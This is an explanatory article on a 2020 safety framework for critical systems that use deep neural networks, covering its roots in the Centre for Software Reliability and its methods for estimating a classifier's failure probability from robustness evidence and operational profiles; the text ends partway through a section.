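# The 2020 safety framework for critical systems using deep neural networks, and its roots in the Centre for Software Reliability

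## What the framework tries to show, and who made it

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network gives the right answers on labelled data. Engineers now use such networks to read camera images for cars and underwater vehicles, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. Builders of older safety-critical equipment, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, have long had to show that it will fail rarely enough before it goes into service. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to make that kind of numerical argument for a system that contains a neural network. They limited it to networks that stay fixed once in use, and worked it out mainly for classifiers, which assign each input one label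 from a set.

### Why a test score or a robustness proof is not enough

The usual evidence about a classifier is its score on a test set, which is made up of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give two reasons not to treat the error rate on that set as the failure rate in service. First, the test set often doesn't resemble what the system will meet, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of images in every category, while some categories occur far more often than others in service. Second, the test set would have to be very large. To show by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 randomly drawn examples with no errors (0.9999 to the power 30,000 is roughly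 0.05). With one error, the assessor needs about 47,000.

Robustness proofs address a different problem, adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. For a given image, verification tools can sometimes prove that no change below a set size will alter the network's label. This guarantee covers only small changes to that image. It doesn't establish how the network behaves on images far from any that the tool checked, how often such images will turn up, or what the rest of the system does with a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat these proofs as support for low-level claims, insufficient on their own to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

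Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that engineers will very rarely achieve a network with no adversarial examples, and that every practical application accepts some level of risk. The proportion of inputs on which the network fails is therefore more useful to an assessor than a yes-or-no verdict on robustness.

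### Safety cases and the two ways of drawing them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A case for a camera on one railway line therefore does not automatically hold on another. Safety cases have been common in Europe for decades, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

Early work on safety cases borrowed its form from theories of argument such as Stephen Toulmin's. At the top stands a claim, for instance that a classifier misreads fewer than one signal in 10,000. An argument explains why certain narrower claims, if true, would establish it. Those claims break down further until each rests on evidence, such as a test record or the output of a verification tool. The 2020 paper draws this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), while Dong and colleagues use Claims, Arguments, Evidence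 (CAE). The vocabularies differ more than the ideas do:

| Part of the safety case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder asserts | Goal | Claim |
| Why narrower assertions support it | Strategy | Argument |
| What it finally rests on | Solution | Evidence |
| An assumption behind a step | Assumption | Side-claim, which needs its own justification |
| A claim argued in another module | Away goal | Sub-case |

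CAE also has a short list of permitted steps, called blocks, which its developers derived from a study of real safety cases. An author may split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with a claim about something equivalent (substitution), make it more precise (concretion), compute or prove a value in it (calculation), or attach evidence directly (evidence incorporation). For example, changing "the classifier is reliable" to "the classifier mislabels fewer than one image in 10,000" is a concretion. Restricting the steps is useful because each kind is open to a particular objection. A reviewer can ask whether the parts of a decomposition cover the whole claim, or whether the two things in a substitution are equivalent.

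### The number at the centre of the argument

Reliability engineers normally measure systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, by counting failures per unit of time. For systems that act only when called on, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act. For a nuclear shutdown system that might be a dangerous rise in temperature, and for a classifier it is one image to label.

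Such probabilities can apply to software because which input comes next is a matter of chance. Engineers have disputed whether they make sense, understandably, since a fixed program, like a fixed network, always gives the same output for the same input. Software engineers describe the chance of each input with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. If demands arrived independently from this profile forever, the fraction that ended in failure would settle at the pfd.

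Machine learning has a closely related quantity, the generalisation error: a classifier's error rate over all possible inputs, weighted by the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times Op(x)$$

where $f_N(x)$ is the label that the network gives to input $x$, $f(x)$ is the correct label, and $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input. The bold 1 is an error indicator, equal to 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. So the formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong.

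Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a camera reading railway signals only ever meets three inputs: a signal in clear daylight (90% of demands), a signal in rain (9%) and a signal against low sun (1%). A classifier that fails only against low sun has

$$G = 0 \times 0.90 + 0 \times 0.09 + 1 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

Another classifier that fails only in rain has a generalisation error of 0.09, nine times as high. On a test set with equal numbers of each input, both classifiers would get one answer in three wrong. If the operator moves the first classifier to a line where low sun accounts for 20% of demands, its error rises from 0.01 to 0.20, although the network is unchanged.

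Each of these conditions actually covers a vast number of different images, and the network gets some of them right, so an error rate for each condition replaces the indicator. With error rates of 0.1% in daylight, 2% in rain and 30% against low sun, the original line gives 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0030 = 0.0057. More than half of the total comes from low sun, which makes up 1% of demands. This is one reason rare inputs get so much attention in this field.

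Generalisation error and pfd coincide here because each input is one demand, each wrong label is one failure, and both quantities weight inputs by the same profile. The average error is a probability of failure if each answer is counted simply as right or wrong. Developers often train networks with a measure that also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, and the average of that measure is not a probability of failure. The 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues renames the quantity the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), and replaces the sum with an integral to allow for continuous inputs.

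The match is less exact when some mistakes are harmless. Calling a red light green is dangerous, but calling a green light red mostly causes delay. A safety claim should count only the dangerous errors, and the same formula does this if the indicator is 1 only for those errors. A harder problem arises when a camera sees the same sign in fifty successive frames. The frames are not independent demands, so an assessor would have to redefine what counts as a demand.

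### Robust and wrong

A robust network is not necessarily reliable. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels every image "dog". It is perfectly robust, because no change to an image can change its answer. But if dogs appear in 5% of the images it receives, it is wrong 95% of the time.

An assessor needs robustness to the correct label, called astuteness, which is the share of inputs in a small region that the classifier gets right. A classifier that always answers "dog" has an astuteness of 1 around a picture of a dog and 0 around a picture of a cat. It would still satisfy the 2020 paper's formal definition of robustness on its own, because that definition requires only that the network's label stay the same under small changes. Adding correctness to the definition means that someone or something has to supply the correct label for images that no one has looked at.

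Conversely, a network can label a test image correctly but mislabel many of the images very close to it, and an ordinary test score will not show these errors.

### Who did what

The 2020 paper has seven authors. Xingyu Zhao, Valentin Robu and David Flynn were affiliated with Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, Alec Banks and James Sharp with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and Michael Fisher and Xiaowei Huang with the University of Liverpool. Huang was the corresponding author. The paper appeared in the proceedings of SafeComp 2020, the 39th edition of a conference on computer safety. The work was funded by Dstl and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, and Zhao and Banks had fellowships from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The paper carries a notice that it should not be taken as the view or policy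 of the Ministry of Defence.

None of the seven gave the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR) as an affiliation. CSR is a research centre founded in 1983 at City, University of London, now City St George's, and its early work helped to establish methods for estimating the probability of failures caused by software. The framework takes its method of inference, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), from CSR. CBI starts from a partial belief about the pfd and gives the worst result consistent with it. The 2020 paper cites *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright, as the first description of CBI. The 2020 paper's worked example of CBI uses a model that Lorenzo Strigini and Povyakalo, both of CSR, published in 2013.

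Zhao is the personal link between the framework and CSR. Zhao completed a doctorate there under Littlewood and Bloomfield, according to the staff page *Xingyu Zhao* at Wuhan University, Zhao's employer since 2026. The thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016), examined how much confidence an assessor can justify that a program will never fail in a given environment. One of its two main themes was how to reason from a few partial beliefs when nobody can credibly state a complete one, which leads to pessimistic answers. The 2020 framework applies that approach to neural networks almost unchanged.

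Zhao continued to work with CSR researchers after the doctorate. The computer science bibliography dblp lists, under *Xingyu Zhao 0001*, papers with Strigini and Kizito Salako of CSR on judging self-driving cars from road tests. While at Liverpool, Zhao wrote another paper with them, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), which deals with conservative claims of the "proven in use" kind.

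Peter Bishop influenced the framework indirectly, through methods that the 2020 paper cites. According to City, University of London's *Peter Bishop*, he is a professor at CSR and chief scientist at Adelard, a safety consultancy, and earlier played a large part in assessing the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. dblp's *Peter Bishop 0001*, which lists his publications up to October 2025, contains no paper with Zhao or Huang, and none with neural networks in its title. But four of the 2020 paper's references are Bishop's. They include the 2011 article, the work with Bloomfield that the paper takes its definition of a safety case from, and work on what happens when a system's operational profile differs from the one used in testing.

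The neural-network part of the framework comes more from Liverpool than from CSR. The 2020 paper draws on earlier work by Huang and others for its evidence from robustness verification, so the framework is better described as combining two research traditions than as a product of CSR.

### From the 2020 framework to the 2022 extension

The 2020 paper sketched how robustness evidence might support a reliability claim, but left much of the calculation open. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues developed the sketch into a reliability assessment model that combines astuteness and the operational profile to estimate pmi. They thanked Strigini for comments on earlier drafts, and their funders included the European Union, EPSRC and Dstl. Dong and colleagues then extended the model and made it part of a safety case for a whole system, with trials on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.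 This work, the 2022 extension, first circulated in December 2021, and the final version appeared in a journal in 2023. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied operational profiles and partial prior beliefs to language models.

The framework has two steps. The assessor first uses evidence from the network's development, including robustness verification, to form an initial degree of confidence that the generalisation error is below some bound. The assessor then uses CBI to raise or lower that confidence based on experience from operation. The 2021 model and the 2022 extension mostly serve the first step, where the 2020 paper's method was least developed.

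## Setting the reliability target and laying out the argument

An assessor who estimates that a classifier mislabels one image in 2,000 must still decide whether that rate is good enough and whether safety requires more than correct labels. Zhao and colleagues address both questions in the top part of their safety case, which is short and leaves most of its branches empty.

Their top claim is that the neural network is sufficiently safe. They support it by arguing that the network has every property that matters for safety, so the assessor first has to list those properties for the application. They suggest doing this with Property Based Requirements, a method of writing requirements as properties of the objects in a system. They then develop one property, reliability. The claim here is that the network's pfd is no higher than a required value, $p_{req}$, and the assessor has to state how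 confident they are in that claim. They put every other property into a single undeveloped goal. A reviewer would naturally ask whether the list is complete, and the paper says only that assessors can add properties as new requirements emerge.

### Interpretability, fairness and privacy

Of these three properties, Zhao and colleagues discuss interpretability in the most detail. Like the generalisation error, their proposed measure adds up the probabilities of inputs, in this case all those for which an explanation of the network's decision agrees with a human's. A score of 0.95 would mean agreement on 95% of inputs in service. The assessor would then follow the same two steps as for reliability, starting from how stable the explanations are under small changes to the input. Zhao and colleagues do not say how to judge whether two explanations agree, and they report no trial.

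The paper illustrates fairness with a lender's network, whose decisions should not depend on race or gender. Privacy means that an observer cannot work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The paper gives no formula for either property, saying only that the same general approach should work once someone has defined a suitable probability. Defining one for fairness may be harder than it sounds, because a small group can fare badly without much effect on an average over all inputs.

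### From a system target to a target for the classifier

Zhao and colleagues do not choose a value for $p_{req}$. They say it should be derived from the target for the whole system, since most safety-critical systems have backups and a classifier's error need not lead to an accident. The system's target might come from a regulator or from human performance. For example, researchers have studied the target of a car 100 times safer than the average human driver.

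Dong and colleagues give a procedure for deriving the classifier's target from the system's. Their top claim concerns the whole vehicle or robot, because software causes no physical harm on its own. They replace "acceptably safe" with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. To justify this, they rely on *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which Adelard produced for Dstl. The assessor must show that the requirements are well defined, cover all the hazards, and satisfy a recognised principle for accepting risk.

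Dong and colleagues identify the hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. A team of experts examines each connection in a system and applies guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" or "too late" to whatever should pass along it. For every deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and mitigations. A mitigation can introduce new safety requirements, so the team may have to repeat the analysis.

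The resulting table is hard to calculate with, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. The team therefore writes out chains of events, each leading from one cause to one consequence, and assembles them into a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted outcome at the top and component failures at the bottom. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the next event, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur to cause it. Engineers can work upwards from component failure probabilities to the probability of the outcome. They can also start from a tolerable probability at the top and look for a practical way to divide it among the components. The classifier's share is $p_{req}$.

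Suppose an operator will accept an underwater vehicle coming too close to a structure on one approach in 10,000 (the figures here are invented). This happens if the thrusters fail, or if the classifier mislabels the structure and a sonar backup doesn't catch the mistake. Thruster failures use up half the allowance, which leaves one approach in 20,000 for mistakes the sonar misses. If the sonar misses one in 100 of the classifier's mistakes, the classifier can mislabel the structure on one approach in 200. If it misses one in ten, the classifier's limit drops to one approach in 2,000. The engineers can then decide whether it is cheaper to improve the sonar or the classifier.

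### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated underwater robot that inspects structures such as pipelines and then docks by itself. The robot must recognise every asset due for inspection, avoid collisions and keep a minimum distance from each recognised asset, among other requirements. Qi, Conmy and colleagues introduced the HAZOP method in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). They divide a system into three levels and search each for hazards, including the internal behaviour of the machine-learning component.

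Dong and colleagues print the part of the analysis that covers the data sent from the object detector to the path-planning software. Under the guide word "wrong value", the cause is misclassification. The possible consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from an asset, a collision and a failed inspection. The mitigations are acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

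If the detector mistakes a gas tank for a floating ball, for example, the planner may set a way-point too close to the tank, and the controller would then steer the vehicle there. In the paper, three intermediate events connect the misclassified asset to the loss of safe distance, and this chain is one path through a larger fault tree.

The paper puts no figure at the top of that tree. Dong and colleagues suggest using the average performance of human divers and remote-control operators as the benchmark, but they lacked adequate data on it and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it. Without that figure, the tree cannot produce a $p_{req}$, so they had no threshold for judging the misclassification rates they later measured.

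Their argument also covers only classification, one of the detector's four functions. It leaves out localisation (working out where an object is), the timing of detection, and tracking, all of which affect safe distance. A vehicle that correctly identifies a gas tank but places it two metres further away than it is can still get too close.

### Why a backup does not multiply reliability

The invented example above used the sonar's failure rate when the classifier is wrong. The sonar's overall failure rate could be much lower, and using that instead would make the system look safer than it is.

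Engineers call a system with two channels, either of which is enough to keep it safe, a 1-out-of-2 system. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If failures were independent, both channels would fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. But once a hard demand has arrived, each channel has a 10% chance of failing, so the probability of a joint failure is

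$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

which is 100 times higher. This still assumes that the channels fail independently of each other on hard demands. If they always fail on the same ones, the backup adds nothing and the system's pfd is 0.001. To reach 0.000001 with the same share of hard demands, each channel would need a pfd of 0.0001, ten times better than simple multiplication suggests. Zhao and colleagues accordingly list the division of a system's target between its channels as an open problem.

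Using separate development teams does not remove the problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the programs were individually extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Still, Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that three programs voting by majority would be five to nine times more reliable than one.

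Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a two-channel design in which an assessor can multiply the probability that one channel fails by the probability that the other is imperfect. The second channel has to be simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in use. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. If the complex channel's probability of failure on demand is 0.001 and the assessor gives a 1% probability that the simple channel is imperfect, the system's probability of failure is at most 0.00001. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, any engineer can do this calculation. Justifying the 1% is harder, and a large neural network is unlikely to qualify as the perfect channel. Zhao and colleagues mention a related design in which the main classifier hands over to a smaller, formally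 verified one whenever its confidence is low. This doesn't help when the main classifier is confident but wrong about an image.

CSR's work on redundant classifiers concerns the losses caused by failures more than whether the classifiers fail together. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, studied classifiers that either raise an alarm or stay silent. Suppose a missed alarm causes a loss of 1, a false alarm causes a loss of 0.3, and two classifiers each have an average loss of 0.16 per demand. If one makes only false alarms and the other only misses alarms, the first is wrong on 53% of demands and the second on 16%, but each of the second's failures causes a larger loss. Salako proved that, in general, the most reliable classifiers among those with the same average loss have the largest losses when they fail.

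This affects how engineers should combine channels. A common rule is to choose the response with the lowest average loss for each combination of outputs. Salako compared this rule with single classifiers that had the same average loss, in 100,000 randomly generated cases where missed alarms were rare and false alarms did little harm. The most reliable single classifier could be right over 100 times as often as the combination. Salako's formulas do not assume that classifiers fail independently, but he doesn't estimate how often two fail together. For $p_{req}$, this means that dangerous and merely inconvenient errors need separate targets, because the overall error rate can fall while dangerous errors become more frequent.

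### How safe is safe enough

Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They add human performance as another, and consider it the most promising for systems that learn.

| Principle | What the new system must achieve | What the assessor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (UK law) | A risk that further effort could not reasonably reduce | The cost and effect of further safety measures |
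| Globally at least equivalent (French railways) | At least the safety of comparable existing systems | The record of a comparable system |
| Substantially equivalent (US medical devices) | Equivalence to a device already on the market | How the earlier device performs |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | No significant added risk for the people with the lowest natural death rate | Death rates and exposure to the system |
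| Human performance | At least the safety of the people who do the job now | How often those people fail |

The UK principle gives developers a rule for when to stop improving a system, but it does not by itself set a numerical target. A target can come from a comparison with existing systems or with people, if somebody has recorded their failures under similar conditions. Road deaths per mile are available for human drivers, but the underwater study found nothing comparable for divers. Even with good data, someone must decide whether to match human performance or beat it by a factor of 100. The stricter target requires 100 times as much evidence, so an assessor who relies only on counting error-free test images would need three million instead of 30,000.

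A well-founded target can also be impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a pfd of $10^{-7}$, and that a later UK reactor design required $10^{-9}$. In their view, the evidence available before a complex system enters service often falls several orders of magnitude short of such figures. They would rather society openly accepted a less strict target, at least early in a system's life, than have engineers stretch the evidence.

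### The objection to failure probabilities for software

Some engineers reject such targets for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor, who work in software safety, point out that programs don't corrode or wear out, and fail only because of mistakes in them. They object mainly to the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run. They describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without fault for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

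Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that practitioners they respect consider numerical claims about design faults a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Someone who prefers better engineering practices to numbers still has to show that those practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a claim about frequency. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence. Zhao and colleagues agree, adding that the behaviour of machine-learning systems is inherently uncertain and that probability is the natural way to express that uncertainty.

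The example of the counter is a weak objection to a fixed classifier that labels each image separately, because such a network keeps no memory of earlier images. It applies more to the tracking and planning software around the network. The leap-year example is harder to answer, because a camera used only in summer may first be exposed to snow in December. The objection is strongest where the operational profile can change without anyone noticing.

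### What current standards ask for

Standards bodies are divided too. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns against using its software levels as failure rates, while IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets through four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that act on demand, SIL 1 corresponds to a pfd between 0.01 and 0.1, and SIL 4 to one between 0.00001 and 0.0001. An advisory annex to IEC 61508 calls for 300,000 failure-free demands to support SIL 4 with 95% confidence.

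The third edition keeps numerical targets, at least in the voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft allows no target below $10^{-5}$ per demand for a single system. According to the draft, engineers cannot in general quantify failures caused by design mistakes, but a developer may treat the target as met after following all the standard's requirements. The draft therefore demands much less than the 2020 framework, since a developer can have a numerical target without measuring a failure rate.

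The draft distinguishes software technology classes for AI. It applies directly to class I, but to class II only together with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI inside safety functions and gives details on machine learning, according to BSI, the UK's standards body. Its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC had not yet published it (IEC, 2026), so the 2010 edition remains current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

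Recent guidance on safety cases for AI comes largely from the University of York. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, start from the whole system, as Dong and colleagues do. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, offer their material as guidance only. Neither document is binding on developers, so any mandatory failure probability has to come from a regulator, a customer or a sector standard.

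## Estimating a classifier's error rate from robustness tests and expected use

Once the classifier has a target, the assessor must estimate how often it will be wrong in service. The 2020 paper suggests two ways to do this before the system has any operating record. The first is to trace the generalisation error back to stages of development, and the second is to use robustness proofs to bound that error.

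### Where a network's errors come from

Zhao and colleagues split the generalisation error into three parts:

$$G = \underbrace{(G - G_{best})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(G_{best} - G^{*})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^{*}}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Here $G$ is the error of the trained network, $G_{best}$ is the lowest error that any network with the same architecture could reach, and $G^{*}$, the Bayes error, is the lowest for any classifier. The Bayes error is above zero when the correct label is uncertain, for instance when two people label the same image differently. Developers deal with it when they define the task and collect the data. The approximation error depends on the architecture they choose, and the estimation error is what training fails to remove.

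Suppose a network has an error of 0.009, the best network of its kind would have 0.005, and the best possible classifier 0.002. Better training could then remove up to 0.004 (the estimation error), and a better architecture another 0.003 (the approximation error). Nobody can observe $G_{best}$ or $G^{*}$ in practice, so the split helps to organise evidence but doesn't produce a number. Zhao and colleagues hoped that good development work might justify some confidence that both errors are zero, but they describe quantifying this link as an open challenge.

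### From verified regions to a bound

Their other idea does produce a number, at least in a one-dimensional example. The possible inputs are points on a line, all equally likely. Around each of several inputs, a verification tool proves that the network's label stays the same over a short stretch. If these stretches cover 97% of the line, the next input has a 3% chance of falling outside them. Zhao and colleagues call the uncovered share ε and conclude that $G \leq \varepsilon$. They describe this as a lower bound on the error, but the formula gives an upper bound, which is what a safety claim needs.

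The bound holds only if the network's label is also correct throughout the verified stretches. If the network mislabels stretches that make up 2% of the line, its error could be as high as 0.05. Zhao and colleagues list one related assumption, that every point in a stretch has the same correct label as the input at its centre. The network must also have labelled that central input correctly. The assessor expresses the remaining doubt, including doubt about the verification tool, as a confidence θ that the bound is true, which becomes the prior belief for the Bayesian step.

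The method fails for images if every possible image counts equally. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Suppose a tool proved the label correct for every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, around all 70,000 images. The proofs would cover at most 70,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴³, of the possible images, so ε would be almost 1. Nearly all the uncovered images are meaningless static that no camera will record, so a usable estimate needs a realistic operational profile.

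### Regions with a single correct label

The 2021 model divides the input space into small cells and assumes that each has one correct label. It takes the justification from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, who introduced r-separation, the property that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2r apart. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel. In MNIST the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.737 apart, and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 0.212. Researchers usually test robustness against changes of 0.1 and 0.031 on these datasets. (Zhao and colleagues write that r is three to seven times the usual change, but those ratios belong to the full distance, 2r.)

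Classes in real datasets are not always well separated. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of 73,257 examples from a set of house-number photographs, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, to get a useful separation. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that five of 13 datasets were not fully separated. In the worst of them, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the rest. Even when a finite sample is separated, the true separation may be smaller, since adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it.

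Researchers also disagree about whether the correct label is always certain. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is correct on every input and on everything within r of it. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, allow for uncertain labels, as with a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They calculated that no classifier could be provably robust and correct on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10. The best method at the time had reached 62.84%. If they are right, some cells have no single correct label, however small the assessor makes them.

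### How the 2021 model works

Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi) in four steps:

1. Cut the input space into cells smaller than r.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell.
3. Estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell, which is one minus its astuteness there.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its error rate and add up the results.

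$$pmi = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

In this formula $m$ is the number of cells, $Op_i$ is the probability of cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate in it. With three cells that have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2,

$$pmi = 0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0227$$

The unweighted mean of the error rates is 0.070, about three times the mean weighted by expected use, because the classifier does worst in the least-used cell.

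Zhao and colleagues estimate the cell probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and averages the bumps into a continuous surface. The height of the surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's size, gives the cell's probability. The data must come from the operational profile, so a training set with balanced categories is usually unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a separate dataset for this step from past operation, simulation and expert knowledge. This dataset needs no labels, so it takes much less work to collect than a test set.

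To find a cell's error rate, the assessor draws random points inside it and counts the network's wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, the model uses that label as the correct answer for the whole cell. If the labels conflict, the model conservatively sets the error rate to 1. Most cells in a large space contain no data, and for these the model takes a majority vote among the network's own answers. If the network gives the same wrong label on 90% of an empty cell, the model treats that label as correct and estimates an error rate of 10%.

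Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. That is enough when there are two labels. With ten labels, a network that is right on 20% of a cell beats guessing, but a wrong label can still win the vote. They accept that the assumption is strong and that people may have to label regions where the network does very badly.

An assessor can use formal proofs instead of sampling and count the share of a cell that the proofs don't cover as errors. Both the 2021 paper and the 2022 extension print the covered share instead, which would give the most thoroughly verified cells the highest error rates.

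### The two-dimensional trials

The main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes, which one can think of as red and green signals. Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) and also tried two synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted mean over cells | Estimated pmi | Printed 97.5% upper bound | Bound recalculated from the printed variance |
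|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

The last two columns differ because of an apparent slip. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. For the Siemens data, the printed variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. Either someone forgot the square root or the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations. Dong and colleagues reprinted the figures.

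The gap between the test error and the estimate is more worrying. If the test data come from the operational profile, as the model assumes, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of pmi, and the two figures should differ only by chance. But the model's estimate is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens data and a tenth of it for the sparse data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the network's robustness, which doesn't explain why a network would do better on random inputs from the profile than on test inputs from the same profile. The empty cells are a more likely cause, because the model assigns an error rate of zero to any empty cell where the network gives the same answer throughout, whether or not that answer is right. The gap is also smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells should be empty.

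The confidence bound also depends on the assumption that the errors in all these estimates are independent, which Zhao and colleagues concede is hard to justify. In the Siemens example, each bump in the density estimate has a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so the probabilities of neighbouring cells are bound to be too high or too low together. If the errors in 62,500 equally uncertain contributions were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their sum would be 250 times as large as if they were independent.

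### Moving to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Zhao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximation from them. They represented each MNIST image with eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 image with 16, and divided this compressed space into cells instead of the pixel space. They tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, this takes about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10.

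The estimated pmi was 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.234 for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 0.0235 and 0.0853. Zhao and colleagues gave no variance for either estimate. They suggest an assessor could treat all untested cells as failures. If the tested cells held 99% of the operational profile, this would add 0.01 to the estimate, so it could not meet a target stricter than one error in 100.

In the 2022 extension, Dong and colleagues no longer try to cover the space with cells. They fit the density in the compressed space, reconstruct an image from each compressed data point, and draw a region around it in the original pixels, with a size based on r. They then choose $k$ of these regions at random and take a weighted average of their error rates:

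$$pmi \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the estimated operational probability of region $i$. With this method the CIFAR-10 estimate rose to 0.315, and the MNIST estimate fell to 0.000474, 77 times lower than in 2021. The MNIST network's training and test errors are the same in both papers, so the change in method probably caused the fall. An assessor with a target of 0.001 would have rejected the MNIST network in 2021 and accepted it in 2022.

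### Does the weighting count the profile twice?

If the data already come from the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, common inputs appear more often among the regions, and each of them also gets a larger weight.

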